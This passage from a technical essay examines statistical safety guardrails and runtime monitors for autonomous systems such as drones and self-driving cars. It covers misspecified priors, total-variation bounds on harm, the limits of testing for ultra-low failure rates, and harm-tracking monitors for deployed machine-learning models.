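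Engineers can use the same approach to assess a monitor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a vehicle monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. They find that if a log records only the combined number of false alarms and misses, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their model treats the decisions as i.i.d., which they call approximate at best. It also assumes the log's labels are correct, although a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.

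### When no theory in the set is true

Statisticians call a prior *misspecified* if it leaves out the truth. The true theory then has zero weight, and no positive threshold is below δ × 0, so the harm bound gives no protection.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the prior includes only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by a fixed factor, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. If the theories give heads a probability of 60% and 40%, then after 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one theory about 10^17 times as probable as the other. A Bayesian would then be practically certain of a false theory, but later tosses would eventually favour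 the other theory, and such reversals would keep happening.

With i.i.d. data, the posterior usually concentrates on the theory closest to the truth in relative entropy, which need not be a cautious one. Suppose the drone's prior gives equal weight to gust rates of 1% and 10%, and the true rate is 3%. The 1% theory is closer. With the threshold at one in a million, the 10% theory drops out of the plausible set after about 600 steps. The guardrail then allows flights that are safe only if strong gusts are rare, and more data only increase the posterior probability of the 1% theory.

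A monitor can do better than the posterior here. At a true rate of 3%, the gambler who bets on a rate of 5% eventually raises an alarm against the theory with a 1% rate. The posterior compares theories with one another, so it can favour a bad theory over a worse one indefinitely, whereas the gambler tests a theory against the data. A careful designer would therefore run a betting monitor against the whole set of theories. This would catch some cases of misspecification, but the monitor would have its own miss rate.

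### A longer list of worlds

A lower bound on the true-theory weight is a claim about the world, even though a designer chooses the prior weights. The weights add up to 1, so at most 1/w theories can have a weight of w or more. Assuming that the true-theory weight is at least w therefore means assuming that the world follows one of the theories on that finite list.

For w = 2^−100, the list has room for about 10^30 theories, far more than the several hundred thousand bets a monitor could run with a deadline of 500 steps. It can also include worlds that no monitor could detect in time. The guardrail blocks action while a dangerous theory remains plausible, so it does not depend on a timely alarm.

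Data cannot confirm that the true theory is on the list, because the posterior does not show which theory is true, or whether any of them is. Lowering w makes the list longer, but it also gives the guardrail more reasons to refuse. Extra refusals may be acceptable for a program that screens DNA orders, but a drone already above a crowd needs some action that is safe under every theory on the list, and if the list is long enough there may not be one.

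## Whether an error that no monitor detects can still cause harm

Monitors and cautious priors both leave some worlds uncovered. One reply is that the uncovered errors hardly matter, because if even the best possible monitor could not tell the real world from the model, accidents can be at most slightly more common in the real world than in the model. This is partly right, and a short proof shows to what extent.

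### From detectability to harm

Let P be the model's law for everything the drone records during a flight, and Q the true law for the same record. Let H be the event that the record shows harm, such as an impact on the accelerometer. The two laws' probabilities for H can differ by at most the total variation distance between them, or TV, so

Q(H) ≤ P(H) + TV

If the safety proof limits P(H) to 0.0001 and the total variation distance (TV) between P and the true law is 0.0002, the true probability of harm is at most 0.0003. When the null class contains many laws, TV can be measured to the nearest law or mixture of laws in the class, because the proof's limit also holds for mixtures.

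As Kraft's theorem implies, TV is also the amount by which the power of the best test for P and Q exceeds its false-alarm rate. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give another interpretation. If a fair coin decides whether the record comes from P or Q, the best guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV). At a distance of 0.0002, that is 50.01%. An error that the best test can barely detect therefore adds very little to the probability of harm. (Harm that leaves every observation unchanged, such as a leak that no sensor measures, is outside this argument.)

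### What a silent monitor leaves open

The best test depends on Q, which nobody knows, so the drone uses some other test. For example, if strong gusts strike only during landings, the gust counter will almost certainly raise no alarm. Yet over 100 steps the true law is about 0.65 away from the model, so the bound allows a probability of harm of up to about 0.65.

For i.i.d. data, Ramdas found that at very low false-alarm rates a single monitor can match the speed of the best specialised monitor against every alternative if and only if a countable list of bets comes arbitrarily close to the best growth rate for each alternative. This condition fails in some of Ramdas's examples, where any single monitor is slower than the best specialised one against some alternative. Even where the condition holds, the result concerns average waiting times as the false-alarm rate α shrinks, so it does not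 guarantee an alarm by a deadline.

A more serious problem is that an error can appear too late for a monitor to prevent harm. Suppose again that the world matches the model for 99 steps and a fatal gust is certain on step 100. The distance over the whole flight is 0.99, because the model gives such a gust a 1% chance. The bound still holds, but it allows harm to be almost certain. The distance is zero over the first 99 steps, which are the only ones a monitor can use to prevent the accident.

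We can separate the two parts. Let D be the distance over the record up to the last recoverable moment, and let L be the average distance between the two laws for what follows, given that record. Then

Q(H) ≤ P(H) + D + L

Only D limits what a monitor can detect in time. L depends on how the world behaves in the last moments before an accident, and a designer has to assume a limit on L. A monitor has to detect errors before the accident, but the reply that undetectable errors are harmless is correct only for errors that stay undetectable even after it.

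### Small distances add up

The bound also adds the distance to the proof's limit instead of multiplying by it. Over independent steps, the total distance is at most the sum of the distances at each step (Kontorovich, 2024, *On the tensorization of the variational distance*). With a distance of 0.00001 per step, 1,000 steps allow a total of up to 0.01. That raises the drone's harm bound about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0101. Yet even with the whole record, the best guess about whether the model is wrong would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

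How close the total distance comes to this sum depends on the kind of error. If strong gusts come on 1.001% of steps instead of 1%, the distance per step is 0.00001, but over 1,000 steps it is only about 0.0013, because ordinary variation in the number of gusts hides most of the difference. If the model instead gives zero probability to a kind of crash that actually has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at each step, the distance over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 0.00995, which is nearly the whole sum.

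A formula from Avital and colleagues for yes-or-no events shows the same pattern. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps while the event is unlikely to happen during the run, and roughly with the square root of that number once the event is common. Unfortunately, safety proofs are mostly about unlikely events.

The result is similar when each step depends on the last. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves a standard result in reinforcement learning about how model errors affect predicted rewards. If the distance for a single step is at most ε from every state, the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. In the paper's worst case, the model predicts that the system will stay in a good state forever, but at each step the system actually has a probability ε of moving to a bad state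 it can never leave, such as a fatal crash.

### Why observation cannot establish very low failure rates

The distance per step must be at most one in 10 million to keep the drone's harm bound from more than doubling. If the error is a crash that the model rules out, engineers would need about 30 million steps (30,000 flights) without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is that low.

Aviation software has to meet stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

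Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed six bugs from a program and measured its failure rate at each stage. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another proposal was to run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the engineers would probably accept an estimate hundreds of times too low. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show that a model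 of joint failures is wrong, but never that it is accurate at such low rates. A statistical monitor has the same limitation when it tests a world model.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued, in part, from Bayesian statistics: if an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. To be highly confident in a billion hours of safe operation, the assessor therefore needs either far more than a billion hours of evidence or strong beliefs from some other source.

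Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second per input, the expected time to the first failure at the same target is as follows:

| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

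They considered these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually need longer for each input and somebody has to check every answer. A program that screens a few DNA orders a day might still benefit, but a flight controller would not.

Nobody has overturned the basic arithmetic since 1993. Simulators can now supply enormous numbers of test hours, but those hours test the software in the simulator's world, so they can't show that the world model is right. Later researchers have looked for other evidence to combine with testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Conservative Bayesian inference adds a prior belief that the system has no faults, and the result depends on that belief.

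Littlewood and Rushby later found conditions under which two moderate probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose the main controller fails on one flight in 10,000, and a much simpler monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any flaw. An accident requires both a controller failure and a flawed monitor. The monitor either has a flaw or doesn't before the flight begins, so the controller failure and the monitor flaw are independent if these probabilities are correct, and the chance of an accident is at most one in 10 million. Engineers can gather evidence for each number separately.

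However, "no flaw" here has to mean that the monitor catches every failure in time. For a statistical monitor, that includes failures caused by errors in the world model, and a monitor that doesn't always raise an alarm will miss some of those. The 1 in 1,000 must therefore include the chance that the world model is wrong in a way the monitor doesn't detect. That chance is hard to estimate, and the same unforeseen weather could make both numbers wrong.

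### Monitors that measure harm

Designers can also monitor the harm itself instead of testing the world model. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed such a monitor for machine-learning models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The user chooses a tolerance and a loss for each prediction, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The monitor computes an upper confidence limit on the average loss before deployment and keeps updating a lower confidence limit on the average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

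The null class therefore contains every world in which the average loss stays within the tolerance, however much else has changed. The false-alarm guarantee holds however long the monitor runs, even if the distribution keeps shifting, as long as the losses have a fixed upper limit and the observations are independent. The method needs the correct answers for at least some predictions, though they can arrive late.

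Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did no consistent harm. Shifting the image did, although a person would arguably find it the mildest of the three changes. In a second experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often. A monitor that tested for any change in the images could have raised alarms about the harmless distortions too.

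Measuring harm also avoids part of the relocation argument. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the acceptable average is known. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,700 outcomes are enough for a test that has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm when the average loss is acceptable, and at most a 1% chance of missing any world in which the average loss over those outcomes is at least five percentage points too high. The bound is uniform, so it covers the banded winds, the landing gusts and errors that nobody has imagined, provided they raise the average loss by that much.

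A monitor that tracks losses can detect an increase only after some of the losses have happened. An excess of five percentage points over 3,700 outcomes means about 185 extra losses, which may be acceptable if they are misread digits but not if they are crashes. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, show that for one such monitor, the expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows. This helps when losses are frequent, but if crashes are severe and rare, the average loss may hardly change before the first one.

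### Recent versions with fewer labels

Correct answers are often expensive to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing ones and a few true answers to correct for that model's bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the predictions are, though better predictions raise the alarm sooner.

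In tests, the method used one true answer and 15 guessed ones at each step. As noise in a set of images increased, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true answers did so at about step 800. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 for the new method and step 530 for the other monitor. Even with the faster method and a generous false-alarm budget of 25%, the system exceeded its limit for about 160 to 220 steps before an alarm.

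Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases without an error and then gets every case wrong. If its normal loss is zero and the tolerance is 5%, its average loss passes the limit only at the 527th mistake. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, as e-detectors do. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead use betting to test whether a model's risk exceeds its limit as the data shift.

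*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) monitors models that keep learning from unlabelled data after deployment, to detect when adaptation is no longer enough. Its version without labels needs assumptions about the quality of its substitute for the true answers. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, this version raised no alarm during the test. *WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors to help engineers find the cause of a failure. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for the model to adapt. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

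### Making small harms come first

A harm-directed monitor can prevent a disaster only if smaller, observable harms usually come first. The drone has to stay within two metres of its marked point, so we can define a near miss as any drift of more than one metre. The assumption is then that harm never happens without a near miss, and that each near miss has a probability of at most c of leading to harm before the fallback can take over. If the monitor switches to a safe fallback at the third near miss, the probability of harm is at most 3c.

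This bound holds in every world that meets the condition, so the designer does not need a list of weather patterns. But c has to be small, and to be 95% confident from observation alone that it is at most 0.0001, engineers would need to see about 30,000 near misses without an accident. This is the same problem as in 1993.

Physical limits can provide a small c without all that data. Suppose the drone never moves faster than two metres per second and the monitor reads its position every tenth of a second. The drone can then move at most 20 centimetres between readings, so the monitor detects a drift with at least 80 centimetres to spare. If the fallback always stops the drone within that distance, c is zero. This still assumes that no gust can push the drone past two metres per second, and a fatal gust would violate that assumption. Engineers can enforce a similar limit on a robot arm by using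 a weak motor, which stays weak even if the software and the world model are both wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, recommend layers of protection that act at different times. In their example, a self-driving car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake with a simple radar would stop the car hard at the last moment. A middle layer, with its own model of the road, could treat the object as possibly dangerous and change lanes earlier. Engineers can provide strong assurance for the brake in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour, whereas the middle layer only has to reduce how often the car needs the brake. Each use of the brake is also recorded as a near miss. But the brake can itself cause harm, for example if another car hits the vehicle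 from behind.

Short deployments also help, because engineers can study the complete record and inspect the drone between flights. If each step adds 0.00001 to the accumulated distance, a 100-step flight limits the total to 0.001, but ten such flights carry the same total risk as one 1,000-step flight. Flying ten drones before flying a thousand also exposes fewer people to an error that only an accident would reveal.

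Reversible actions give the monitor more time. If a company holds each approved DNA order for two days before shipping it, anything it learns in that time can still prevent harm. Some observations that would have come after the last recoverable moment now come before it, so part of L moves into D.

Many physical tasks offer no such delay. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that in long tasks, an early mistake may not become apparent until after physical contact or when few ways to recover remain. Some faults also cause no small harms before a serious one. A lower speed limit and a better monitor may both fail to prevent a crash caused by a cracked rotor blade, so engineers need to inspect the blades or add a spare rotor.
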